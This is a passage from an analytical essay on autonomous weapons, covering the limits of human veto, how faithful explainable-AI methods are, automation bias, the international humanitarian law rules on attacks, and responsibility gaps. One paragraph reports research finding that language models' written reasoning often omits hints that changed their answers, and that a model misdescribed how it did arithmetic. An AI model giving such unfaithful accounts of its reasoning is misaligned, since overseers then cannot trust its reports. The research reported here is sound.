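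Time is often too short for any explanation. Puscas writes that in the Patriot accidents of 2003 the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. (According to the RAF inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute for the whole engagement.) In ten seconds an operator can read "anti-radiation missile" on a screen and perhaps a reason such as "descending, no reply to query", but cannot study the weights of twenty factors.

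When communications are lost, the operator has no display. Wood and Rebera imagine a recognition system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If the alert goes to a guard, the guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon beyond the range of its data link, nobody can stop the attack.

A rough calculation shows how much these two limits matter. Suppose a group of munitions makes 50 mistaken selections during a campaign. The link works 80 per cent of the time, the operator has enough time to examine half of the selections that arrive, and the operator recognises 60 per cent of the mistakes examined. The share of mistakes that the operator stops is

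0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

or 12 out of 50. If a much better explanation raised the last figure from 60 to 90 per cent, the operator would stop 18. Even a perfect one would stop only 20, and the other 30 strikes would go ahead. (All these figures are invented, and they treat the link and the time available as independent. In a real war the enemy would probably jam the link where decisions were already most hurried.)

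Designers could make the munition abandon its attack whenever the link fails. That would prevent the unseen mistakes but give the enemy a simple way to stop every attack.

### How engineers explain a learned system

The most direct way to explain a choice is to use a model simple enough to read. A decision tree might classify a vehicle by whether it is longer than six metres, has tracks, and has a turret. Anyone can follow these steps to the conclusion. This works well when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as length and speed, but it is much harder with raw images, where each input is the brightness of one pixel.

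For images, engineers often use a heat map, also called a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the program's answer. One common kind measures how much the program's score *S* for "tank" would change if the brightness *x* of a pixel changed slightly, which is the derivative ∂*S*/∂*x*. The software calculates this for every pixel and colours the picture accordingly. If the brightest colours fall on the dirt track rather than the vehicle, designers can see that the program may be relying on the track to identify the tank.

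Another approach leaves the network alone and fits a simpler explanation to its answers afterwards. In a method called LIME, software divides the picture into patches, hides random selections of them, and records the network's score each time. It then looks for the weights *w* that make a simple sum match those scores as closely as possible:

score ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

Each *z* is 1 if that patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A weight of 0.5 for the dirt track and 0.1 for the turret would mean that, for this picture, hiding the track lowers the score five times as much as hiding the turret. The sum approximates the network only for pictures close to the original. Puscas notes that LIME has sometimes been unreliable.

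The most ambitious method, mechanistic interpretability, looks inside the network for patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept, such as "caterpillar tracks". Researchers then strengthen or suppress a pattern and check whether the network's answer changes as expected. A successful intervention is better evidence than a heat map because it shows that the pattern affects the answer. The work is slow, partly because a single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things, although researchers disagree about how common this is.

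### Are the explanations true?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the program actually did. An explanation can sound plausible without being faithful, and a hurried operator cannot tell whether it is.

Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. An image classifier produced two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a transverse flute. The maps were almost the same. They showed which pixels mattered, but not why those pixels should suggest a flute.

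In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps more systematically. They replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones, so that it could no longer recognise anything, and drew the maps again. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change completely. Some methods passed, but others produced maps that looked much as before, apparently because they traced the outlines of objects in the picture.

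Language models can also describe their reasoning in words, which is easier to read but not obviously more reliable. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer.

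The same year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers got a satisfying account of the model's computation for only about a quarter of the prompts they traced.

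The percentages don't transfer to weapons, because these models are now well out of date and a munition's seeker is a different kind of system from a chatbot. But explanations need testing as much as the weapon does, and the same methods can be used to check them. Testers can randomise a seeker's network, or plant a misleading cue in its pictures, and see whether the explanation changes as it should. Boothby expects engineers to make AI systems easier to explain, but wrote in June 2026 that it was unclear how much progress they had already made.

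### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Even a faithful explanation helps only if people decide better with it. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin (2016) reported an encouraging result in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the paper that introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its answers, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

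*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a much larger study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, was less encouraging. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a computer model that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants saw how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the result. Those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at guessing its predictions. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as badly overpricing a flat with an odd layout. The researchers thought the extra information had probably overloaded them.

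The students judged whether a classifier was sound in general, roughly as a tester does, while the people pricing flats judged one answer at a time, as an operator does. Together, the results support Wood's view that explanations help designers and troubleshooters more than they help the soldiers who use a weapon, although neither experiment involved soldiers, weapons or a ten-second limit.

Wood adds that explanations may cause over-trust. Officers may assume that anyone with general training can supervise any system that explains itself, and so neglect the long training with one particular system that would teach operators when to doubt it. This argument is plausible, but Wood presents no measurements to support it.

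Automation bias, which probably played a part in the Patriot accidents, does not depend on explanations. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in a military scenario for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve in International Security* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers are similar, a one-day introduction to a weapon's AI might make them more likely to over-rely on it than either no training or much longer training would.

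More reliable machines can make the problem worse. Puscas describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a system is, the less attention its supervisors pay and the less able they are to take over when it fails. Text alerts and small search tasks may keep operators attentive for longer, but the experts Puscas consulted had more confidence in giving them real work to do. An engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory concluded from experience with such systems that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Showing the crew the system's reasons would not change that if nobody questioned them.

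### Should the law require an explanation?

The British advocacy group Article 36, named after the treaty article on legal reviews, wants states to make "explicability" a legal requirement. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* claims that an opaque system makes it harder to predict outcomes and to hold people accountable for them. Civilian law has already responded to this problem by giving people some right to an explanation of automated decisions, and a weapon can do far more serious harm than a rejected loan. A similar rule for weapons would prohibit some designs and give reviewers and courts a standard for checking the rest.

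The rule would not require soldiers to read code. In the podcast episode *Predictability & understanding technology* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Richard Moyes compares the user of a weapon with someone on a video call, who knows well enough what the software does without knowing how it works. His test is whether users can say, before activating the weapon, which external conditions will trigger the use of force. A Harpy's crew pass easily, but a crew would fail if the weapon could alter its target profile after launch, or if they could say only that it attacks whatever its training has led it to classify as a tank.

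Article 36 wants users to understand the weapon because, in its view, they can't otherwise predict what the weapon will do in a particular place. So it doesn't propose to accept explanations instead of predictions.

One objection is that the terms are vague, so a state could promise explicable weapons and mean very little by it. Marijan found that "transparency" can cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability, and governments argued over such words in 2026.

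Courts do, however, give vague words a more specific meaning. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. An army could also make Moyes's test measurable, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team checked understanding by asking people to guess what the model would predict. It could show a crew a hundred new scenes and count how often they correctly say whether the weapon would attack, but states would still have to agree on a pass mark.

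Another objection is that explainable models may be less accurate. According to Puscas, models that are easy to explain are far less powerful. Rudin has argued that the difference in accuracy is often negligible when the inputs are meaningful quantities, but recognising vehicles in images is one of the tasks at which opaque networks do best. If an explainable weapon hits more civilians than an opaque one, it is hard to see why the law should require it.

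The answer depends on where the weapon will be used. Suppose an opaque classifier makes mistakes 1 per cent of the time in tested conditions and 40 per cent of the time elsewhere. A readable one makes mistakes 3 per cent of the time in tested conditions but only 10 per cent elsewhere, because its designers could see and correct its worst faults. If *q* is the proportion of use in untested conditions, the overall error rates in per cent are 1 + 39*q* for the opaque classifier and 3 + 7*q* for the readable one. The opaque classifier is therefore safer only when *q* is below 1/16, or about 6 per cent. These figures are invented, and they assume that the designers corrected the faults they could see. Without those corrections, the readable classifier would have no such advantage.

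### People are opaque too

The most serious objection to a legal duty is that humans would fail to meet it. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019) compares the demand for explainable AI with the limits of human deliberation. Wood similarly argues that we trust other people without being able to see how they reach their decisions. A soldier who says "I thought he had a gun" may be sincere but wrong about what prompted the shot.

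Boothby replies that investigators can identify, understand and learn from human errors, whereas doing so with an AI system may be impossible or take too long. This slightly overrates human explanations, since people's accounts of their own mistakes are often guesses made afterwards. A better reply is that a commander can anticipate many of a soldier's mistakes without any account of the soldier's brain, because everyone has a lifetime's experience of how people behave when they are tired, frightened or angry. Another is that a fault in a classifier is present in every munition that carries it, whereas a soldier's odd habit is confined to that soldier.

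In one respect, a machine can be easier to investigate than a person. If a weapon has recorded its sensor readings and saved an exact copy of its software, engineers can rerun the decision with one detail changed, such as asphalt in place of the dirt track, and see whether that detail mattered. Nobody can put a soldier back in the same street with the same memories. This advantage can disappear if a system can rewrite its own program during an operation because, as Wood and Rebera mention, people may be unable to establish afterwards which code was running.

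The objection therefore shows that the law should not require a complete account of every calculation, which no soldier could give either, but it doesn't justify allowing a weapon that people know less about than they do about soldiers.

### After the strike

Once a weapon has struck, it is too late to predict its choice, and investigators can only try to explain it. Spazian and colleagues write that an assessment after use has to establish why the system behaved as it did, and whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated the effects. Logs alone may not be enough for this. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that a lack of explainability makes failures harder to diagnose, and engineers who can't diagnose a failure can't be confident they have corrected it.

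The *Vincennes* case shows the value of good records. The ship's data tapes proved that Flight 655 had been climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code. Without them, the Navy might have had to rely on the crew, several of whom sincerely remembered the aircraft descending. The investigators could recommend a better altitude display, and the Navy began a research programme on how people make tactical decisions under stress.

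The investigators knew who had reported what and when, but the Navy punished nobody. An explanation gives a court or a commander the facts they need to assign responsibility, but they still have to be willing to use them. It can also clear people by showing that the fault lay in something they could not have known about.

The Navy could use what it learned from the tapes to protect only later flights. The same delay would matter more with autonomous weapons that share their software. If an army launches 200 munitions in one night and all of them misidentify the same kind of farm vehicle, investigators may need a week to explain the first mistake. By then the munitions launched that night will already have struck, and only those still in storage can be corrected.

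## What does the law require an attacker to foresee?

The rules on attacks apply mainly to what people knew, or should have found out, before they used the weapon, because an investigation can explain a mistaken strike only after someone has suffered it. The most important of these rules are in Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel and several other military powers have not joined this treaty, but the ICRC regards its main rules on attacks as customary law, which binds them too.

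### Four rules about the future

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These are attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks that use a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, and attacks that use a weapon or method "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". The first kind concerns aiming and the third concerns the attack's effects, so an attacker has to know something about both.

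The word "specific" is hard to interpret here. The ICRC argues that users must make sure that whatever triggers a strike will be a military objective when the weapon hits it. This is less strict than reading "specific" to mean one particular radar, which would make every launch of a Harpy over an area with several radars illegal.

Article 51(5)(b), the rule of proportionality, also prohibits disproportionate attacks. An attacker must compare the civilian harm that "may be expected" with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", and so must forecast both. According to the ICRC, the harm includes reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its electricity. Hypothetical gains do not count towards the advantage.

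Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The duty to call off an attack continues after launch, which is a problem for fire-and-forget weapons. The ICRC maintains that instructions given in advance are not enough on their own.

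Article 36 requires a legal review long before any attack. The reviewers have to forecast how a weapon will behave in its normal or expected uses. A favourable review therefore does not settle whether a particular launch is lawful, and the commander must still forecast how the weapon will behave in that attack. In the ICRC's view, a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets.

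| Rule | What people must know | Who | When | Act or effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51(4) | What the weapon will strike, and whether its effects will stay within legal limits | Whoever plans, orders or launches the attack | Before launch | Both |
| Article 51(5)(b) | The likely civilian harm and military advantage | The same people | Before launch | Effects |
| Article 57 | Whether the targets are military, who else is in danger, and whether another weapon or target would endanger fewer people | The same people, and anyone who can still stop the attack | From planning until the strike, as far as feasible | Both |
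| Article 36 | How the weapon behaves in its normal or expected uses | The state's reviewers | During development or purchase, and after important changes | Both, for a whole class of uses |

### When does the attack begin?

These rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary. With a rifle, the time of the attack is obvious. But an autonomous weapon may strike several times, hours after anyone last touched it, and lawyers disagree about whether those strikes are one attack or many and when the attack starts.

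The ICRC argues that each engagement is a separate attack, and that all of them begin when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that only people can make the legal judgements, and that activation is the last moment when they can be sure of making them. A 1996 protocol on mines offers some support, because several of its rules apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. On this view, users judging the possible strikes at launch must allow for all "reasonably foreseeable" changes before each one. A user who launches at dusk should expect commuters in the morning, but perhaps not a convoy of refugees from a town that was peaceful the night before.

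An older dispute concerns how to measure military advantage. Several states, including Germany and the United Kingdom, assess it for the attack as a whole. Destroying one spare radar might achieve very little, but destroying twelve in an hour might let a bomber force through. The ICRC accepts that users may judge each strike in light of the whole attack if the strikes belong together. Otherwise, each strike needs its own justification.

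### The reasonable commander

In the autumn of 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his retreating troops to destroy homes and other buildings across Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. The Soviet pursuit never came. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Rendulic of other crimes in 1948 but acquitted him on this charge, because the danger had seemed urgent given the information he had.

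Lawyers call the resulting principle the Rendulic rule. Under it, courts judge commanders on their assessment of the information reasonably available when they made the decision, as Wood (2026) explains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. A sincere assessment is not enough, however. In the 2003 *Galić* case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected.

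This standard does not require certainty. The treaty refers to harm that "may be expected" and precautions that are "feasible". A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the same tribunal called the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute". The standard is also stricter for people who are in a position to find out more. Wood compares infantry clearing a trench, who can see and hear whether an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, with the crew of a fast aircraft, who usually can't.

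A reasonable commander also does not need to know everything that happens inside the weapon. An artillery officer, for example, does not need to understand the chemistry of the propellant. But a commander does need to know something about the mechanism, as the ICRC shows with laser-guided bombs. The commander has to know that the bomb follows a laser, because smoke can block the beam and send the bomb elsewhere. Similarly, the user of an autonomous weapon has to know what its sensors measure, what triggers it, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception affects it. Most of this concerns how the weapon behaves, which a commander can learn from trials, manuals and technical advisers.

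Commanders cannot rely on ignorance they could have avoided. They must do everything feasible to obtain the information they need, so a commander who could have ordered a reconnaissance flight has a poor defence if they say they didn't know fishing boats were in the area. They may also have to choose a weapon that lets them know more. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If an army could just as well send a drone with a camera and an operator, it can't launch a fire-and-forget munition and then claim as a defence that nobody could see the street.

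### Must the attacker understand the weapon, or only predict it?

The ICRC (2021) recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Read strictly, this would prohibit a weapon that fails any one of the three tests.

The ICRC reasons from existing law, which prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. If users of an autonomous weapon cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike, they cannot limit the weapon's effects. If they cannot explain why it struck a particular person, it is harder to hold anyone to account. If its workings are opaque, neither reviewers nor users can determine whether it is lawful.

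In its 2025 paper, the ICRC separated two prohibitions that its earlier wording had combined. The first covers weapons whose design makes their effects too hard to understand, predict and explain in any normal use. The second covers using an otherwise acceptable weapon in circumstances where its user cannot foresee the effects well enough. The ICRC compares both cases to "blind firing". It thinks the first prohibition would probably cover weapons that continue to learn during an attack and complex swarms whose behaviour people can forecast only as a range of probabilities.

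The argument is strongest for a weapon that can change its own target profile after launch. Its user cannot say what it will attack, so it is hard to see how they could direct it at a military objective. The ICRC's claim that opacity also prevents users from directing a weapon is less convincing for a locked version of the warship classifier, because a navy can predict its behaviour in familiar waters without understanding how it works. Articles 51 and 57 contain no separate duty to explain, so under these articles understanding a weapon matters mainly because it helps users predict what the weapon will do.

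The word "sufficiently" might keep the locked classifier outside the ICRC's proposed prohibition. The ICRC concedes that existing law "does not hold all the answers", which is one reason it wants a new treaty. The prohibition is therefore partly an interpretation of the law and partly a proposal to change it.

*Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about weapons that learn. Hua accepts that they are unpredictable and inscrutable, but denies that this alone makes them unlawful. Article 57 imposes a duty of "constant care" for civilians, which the treaty does not define. Many writers interpret it as requiring meaningful human control, such as a person's approval before each attack. Hua replies that the duty exists to spare civilians, so whether human control helps to do that is a question of fact. If a machine would spare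 more civilians without supervision, the duty might even require people not to supervise it.

Hua instead adopts a test from the military lawyer Alan Schuller, under which a weapon is "unlawfully autonomous" if people cannot reasonably predict that it will comply with IHL. They need to predict only the behaviour that matters for compliance, much as the chess program's owner needs to foresee only the win. Schuller rejects a stricter standard because near-certainty is unattainable in war, and a looser one because it would let people blame the computer.

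Hua adds that a weapon should meet a higher standard, "optimal predictability", where feasible. Soldiers under fire cannot search for the most lawful option, but engineers can program a machine to maximise the probability of a goal. Hua also wants testers to try the weapon with many different operators, because some will trust it too much and others will override it when its choice looks strange but is right.

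Schuller's test is a good reading of the treaty, because it concerns the effects that Articles 51 and 57 are meant to limit. Hua's claims about what machines could do are less convincing. A machine that maximises its own estimate of compliance will comply only as often as the estimate is right, and the hard part of making that estimate is recognising civilians. Hua's view that the extra programming would cost very little is true only if somebody has already turned the law into a goal that a computer can measure.

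Hua's example of the danger of human interference is also flawed. A weapon plans a strike that would kill ten civilians, and its supervisor chooses another target that looks more lawful. As printed, the supervisor's choice kills fewer than ten civilians, which would support human interference, so Hua presumably meant to write "more than ten".

### How much risk is too much?

Neither "sufficiently" nor "reasonably" has a numerical threshold. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues object that the ICRC's prohibition requires a line between predictable and unpredictable weapons, although predictability is a matter of degree. They also argue that predictability should not be the only consideration, because a very unpredictable component may be acceptable if it can do little harm to people.

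They propose a risk assessment adapted from reports on climate change. Assessors would consider the hazard (such as the size of the warhead), who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what safeguards exist. They would then place each danger in a grid by severity and likelihood. In the example grid, a "major" harm counts as a low risk if its likelihood is below 20 per cent, a high risk between 20 and 60 per cent, and an extreme risk above that.

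The most useful part of the proposal is its correction for weak evidence. If assessors think a targeting error is unlikely but have little evidence for this, they can treat it as though it were in the next higher band of likelihood. This takes account of the strength of the evidence, which a single probability does not show. A crew who estimated a 10 per cent chance of a mistake after a thousand realistic trials know much more than a crew who guessed 10 per cent.

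The grid is very coarse. A weapon with a 15 per cent chance of destroying a block of flats would count as low risk, which few people would accept. Blanchard and colleagues call the grid an initial framework and leave the real thresholds to negotiation.

There is a more serious difficulty with the next step, in which the international community decides how much risk to tolerate. Blanchard and colleagues suggest a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

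(*I* × *a*) / (*C* × *b*)

Here *I* is how far the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, *C* is how important the competing interest, such as national security, is in the case at hand, and *a* and *b* are the general weights of the principle and the interest. A higher result favours protecting the principle. They decline to assign numbers. As an illustration, suppose *a* and *b* are equal and *I* is 4. If *C* is 2, the result is 2. If a government insists that its survival is at stake and raises *C* to 16, the result falls to 0.25.

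This is a reasonable way to think about which weapons states should permit, but it does not describe the existing law. Article 51(5)(b) requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but no military advantage can justify directing attacks at civilians or using weapons that cannot be directed at a military target. Risk assessment can therefore help reviewers and treaty negotiators, who have to judge a weapon across many uses, but a commander who relied on it alone could wrongly conclude that an illegal attack was justified. Blanchard and colleagues do allow for the assessment to result in a complete prohibition.

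### Is a foreseeable mistake unlawful?

Wood thinks that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that the law does not contain. Bombs and shells cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and the law does not require them to. It places that duty on the people who use them. Wood therefore asks whether a weapon is "predictable enough for a particular mission", and treats limits on its abilities as restrictions on where a commander may use it.

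In Wood's main example, an enemy headquarters contains many officers and between five and ten civilian staff. Destroying it would be valuable enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or send an autonomous drone that shoots people it identifies as soldiers. The drone sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful, because the attacker directs it at the headquarters just as they would direct the bomb. It may even be compulsory, since Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the less harmful method.

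The example shows that an imperfect weapon can be better than a lawful alternative. But it assumes the attacker can foresee which objects the drone will confuse and roughly how many people will die as a result, so few critics would call the weapon unpredictable. The choice between two weapons is also artificial, because Article 57 applies to every feasible option. A similar drone with an operator who approved each shot might spare the cleaners too.

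Wood argues that the attack is the human act of sending the drone against the headquarters, which would make the dead cleaners incidental harm. The ICRC argues that each engagement is a separate attack, so on its view the drone's user has launched several attacks on civilians. The ICRC would prohibit the drone anyway, because it wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The same disagreement arises over vehicles. Wood imagines using an anti-tank weapon in an area where it might also attack heavy construction machinery. He says this could be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the advantage. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack if its user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

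Each argument is more convincing about a different kind of mistake. Soldiers sometimes shoot at the wrong vehicle after taking every reasonable precaution, and the law does not treat each such error as a crime, so it would be odd to demand perfection from a machine. But when a commander knows that a weapon cannot tell excavators from tanks and that there are excavators in the area, a strike on one is hardly incidental, because the weapon aimed at it. Proportionality concerns people and objects harmed during an attack on something else, and extending it to cover predictable misidentification would weaken the separate duty to verify targets.

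Wood also goes too far in suggesting that a weapon's lawfulness depends only on what its users know. Article 51(4) covers weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective, and Article 36 requires states to check for such problems before a weapon has any users.

### A missile launcher in a crowded city

An example makes it easier to see how these positions work in practice. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, UNIDIR, 2026) describes imaginary operations that states can use to test their views. In one of them, a state called Alpha wants to destroy a mobile anti-aircraft missile launcher and its radar in Beta Prime, a densely populated enemy city. The launcher moves between narrow streets, transmits only briefly, and disguises its signals as civilian communications. If Alpha waits for a clearer identification,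 the launcher may move deeper into the city. Alpha's forces have authority to attack only a positively identified launcher.

Persi Paoli and colleagues do not specify a weapon or draw legal conclusions. Suppose Alpha has a munition like the Harpy. Its designers must choose between a strict signature, which will miss the disguised radar, and a looser one, which may match civilian transmitters.

In the favourable version of the scenario, several kinds of sensor place the launcher within one block, its signal is distinguishable from civilian ones, and few people are nearby. Alpha could confine the munition to that block for ten minutes. Alpha's commander could then foresee what the munition would hit and estimate the harm, but could tell little from quiet streets about how many people were at home. If the warhead were small and the commander knew something about the buildings, this foresight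 would probably satisfy existing law on all four views. It would not satisfy the treaty the ICRC wants, which would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

In the adverse version, tall buildings and smoke degrade the sensors, confidence in the identification is limited, and families live beside the launcher. The commander's foresight would not be enough under any of the four views, and the attack would breach Alpha's own orders.

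The uncertain version divides them. Decoy transmitters produce conflicting reports, and the number of civilians changes unpredictably. Suppose the commander estimates a 70 per cent chance that the munition will hit the launcher and kill two civilians, a 10 per cent chance that it will hit an aerial on a block of flats and kill fifteen, and a 20 per cent chance that it will find nothing and crash harmlessly. The expected number of civilian deaths is

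0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.9

On Wood's approach, the commander could weigh 2.9 deaths against the value of reopening the airspace over the city, and might lawfully attack if no safer method were available. On the ICRC's approach, a strike on the flats is reasonably foreseeable and would be unlawful, so the commander must exclude that possibility or not launch. Hua would ask whether a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the flats makes compliance reasonably predictable, but gives no figure for "reasonably". On Blanchard and colleagues' grid, a 10 per cent chance of hitting the flats is a low risk, but it becomes a high risk after the correction for weak evidence.

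The correction seems right, because the 10 per cent is little more than a guess, and the enemy chose the decoys to defeat this kind of estimate. If the true chances were 40 per cent for the launcher and 40 per cent for the flats, the expected toll would be 6.8 deaths, and the attack would be much less likely to succeed. A reasonable commander who could not tell that situation from the one originally estimated could not foresee the effects of the attack well enough to launch it. They would first have to do whatever was feasible to learn more, such as sending a surveillance drone to look at the roof. The risk that the launcher will escape affects what is feasible, but it does not make the estimate more reliable.

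### Disputes about law and disputes about machines

Better technology could settle some of these disagreements. The ICRC believes that an autonomous weapon cannot reliably recognise surrender, because the same gesture can mean different things in different contexts. Wood replies that the law protects only soldiers who clearly express their intention to surrender, and that machines can already recognise patterns such as raised hands. Testers could measure how often a given system recognises surrender correctly in different conditions. They could also test whether Hua's learning weapons, if anyone builds them, spare more civilians than supervised ones.

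Testing cannot determine whether each strike is a separate attack, whether a commander may average a lawful strike with an unlawful one, or whether users must be able to explain a weapon they can already predict. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that many disagreements about how IHL applies to autonomous weapons are older disagreements about the law itself, which these weapons amplify. States could tolerate the ambiguity while a pilot or gunner chose each target, because one decision usually led to one strike. A commander who launches fifty munitions at once has to know, before any of them finds a target, whether the law requires one judgement for the whole launch or a separate judgement for each strike.

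## Who is responsible for a strike that nobody predicted?

A commander may judge an attack carefully and still launch a weapon that does something nobody expected. The Asser Institute's *New publication Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, a summary of work by the legal scholar Marta Bo, describes a hypothetical case in which a weapon programmed to attack tanks instead attacks a bus full of civilians. If a soldier had fired at the bus, investigators would start with the soldier, but it may be hard to find anyone to blame when nobody chose the bus as a target.

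### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. It starts from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose what to do. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible because nobody expects candles to explode.

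Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because no manual can describe behaviour the machine has not yet learned. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, which the manufacturer could not have predicted. He concludes that for a growing class of such events, nobody has enough control to take responsibility.

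In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the buyers about the risk and could not predict what the machine would learn. He compares this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thinks it would also be unfair to blame the commander, whose orders influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it. Nobody can punish the machine either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

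Both arguments combine a moral premise, that blame requires control or foresight, with a factual one, that nobody controls or foresees what the machine does. Only the factual premise depends on unpredictability. Matthias attributes the unpredictability mainly to learning during use, so his argument hardly applies to a Harpy or any weapon with locked software. Sparrow also accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were morally similar to long-range artillery.

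Sparrow argues that autonomy is more than unpredictability, because people expect smart weapons to be more reliable than dumb ones. The future machines he describes would act on ends of their own. But he admits that the sense in which they "could" choose differently remains "somewhat mysterious". If a weapon has no ends of its own, only its unpredictability could excuse the commander from responsibility.

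### Foreseeing a risk without foreseeing the event

The premise that people are not responsible for harm they could not predict is ambiguous, because it could refer to the particular harm or to the kind of harm. A man who drops bricks from a motorway bridge at night cannot predict which car he will hit, or whether he will hit one at all, but nobody would accept this as an excuse. He could foresee the kind of harm he might cause, and he had no good reason to risk it. The same is true of a commander who sends a weapon to attack tanks in a city when nobody has tested whether it can recognise a bus.

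Devitt makes a similar distinction with two archers. An expert waits for a lull in the wind before shooting, while a novice shoots rashly. Neither can steer the arrow once it has left the bow, but only the novice was careless. If something unforeseeable then carries the expert's arrow into a bystander, the result is terrible, but the expert has not acted immorally.

Matthias considers a statistical reply in a footnote and rejects it. Even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, he writes, this does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors, so it does not help to assign responsibility. But somebody decided to accept the other 3 per cent. Suppose each launch of a munition has a 3 per cent chance of killing civilians by mistake, and the mistakes are independent. A crew who launch one munition will probably cause no such deaths. A staff officer who approves 200 launches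 faces a chance of at least one mistake of

1 − 0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

It is fair to ask an officer to justify a series of launches when the officer knows that one will almost certainly go wrong, even if the officer cannot say which.

This reply leaves a smaller gap for harms that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, even after proper testing and with sensible limits. People already accept some gaps of this kind. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

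Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. But if a weapon typically kills people in ways its users did not intend, its users will soon be able to foresee that. So this kind of responsibility gap can hardly be both common and lasting. The main exception is the first large use of a new weapon, before anyone has learned what mistakes it makes.

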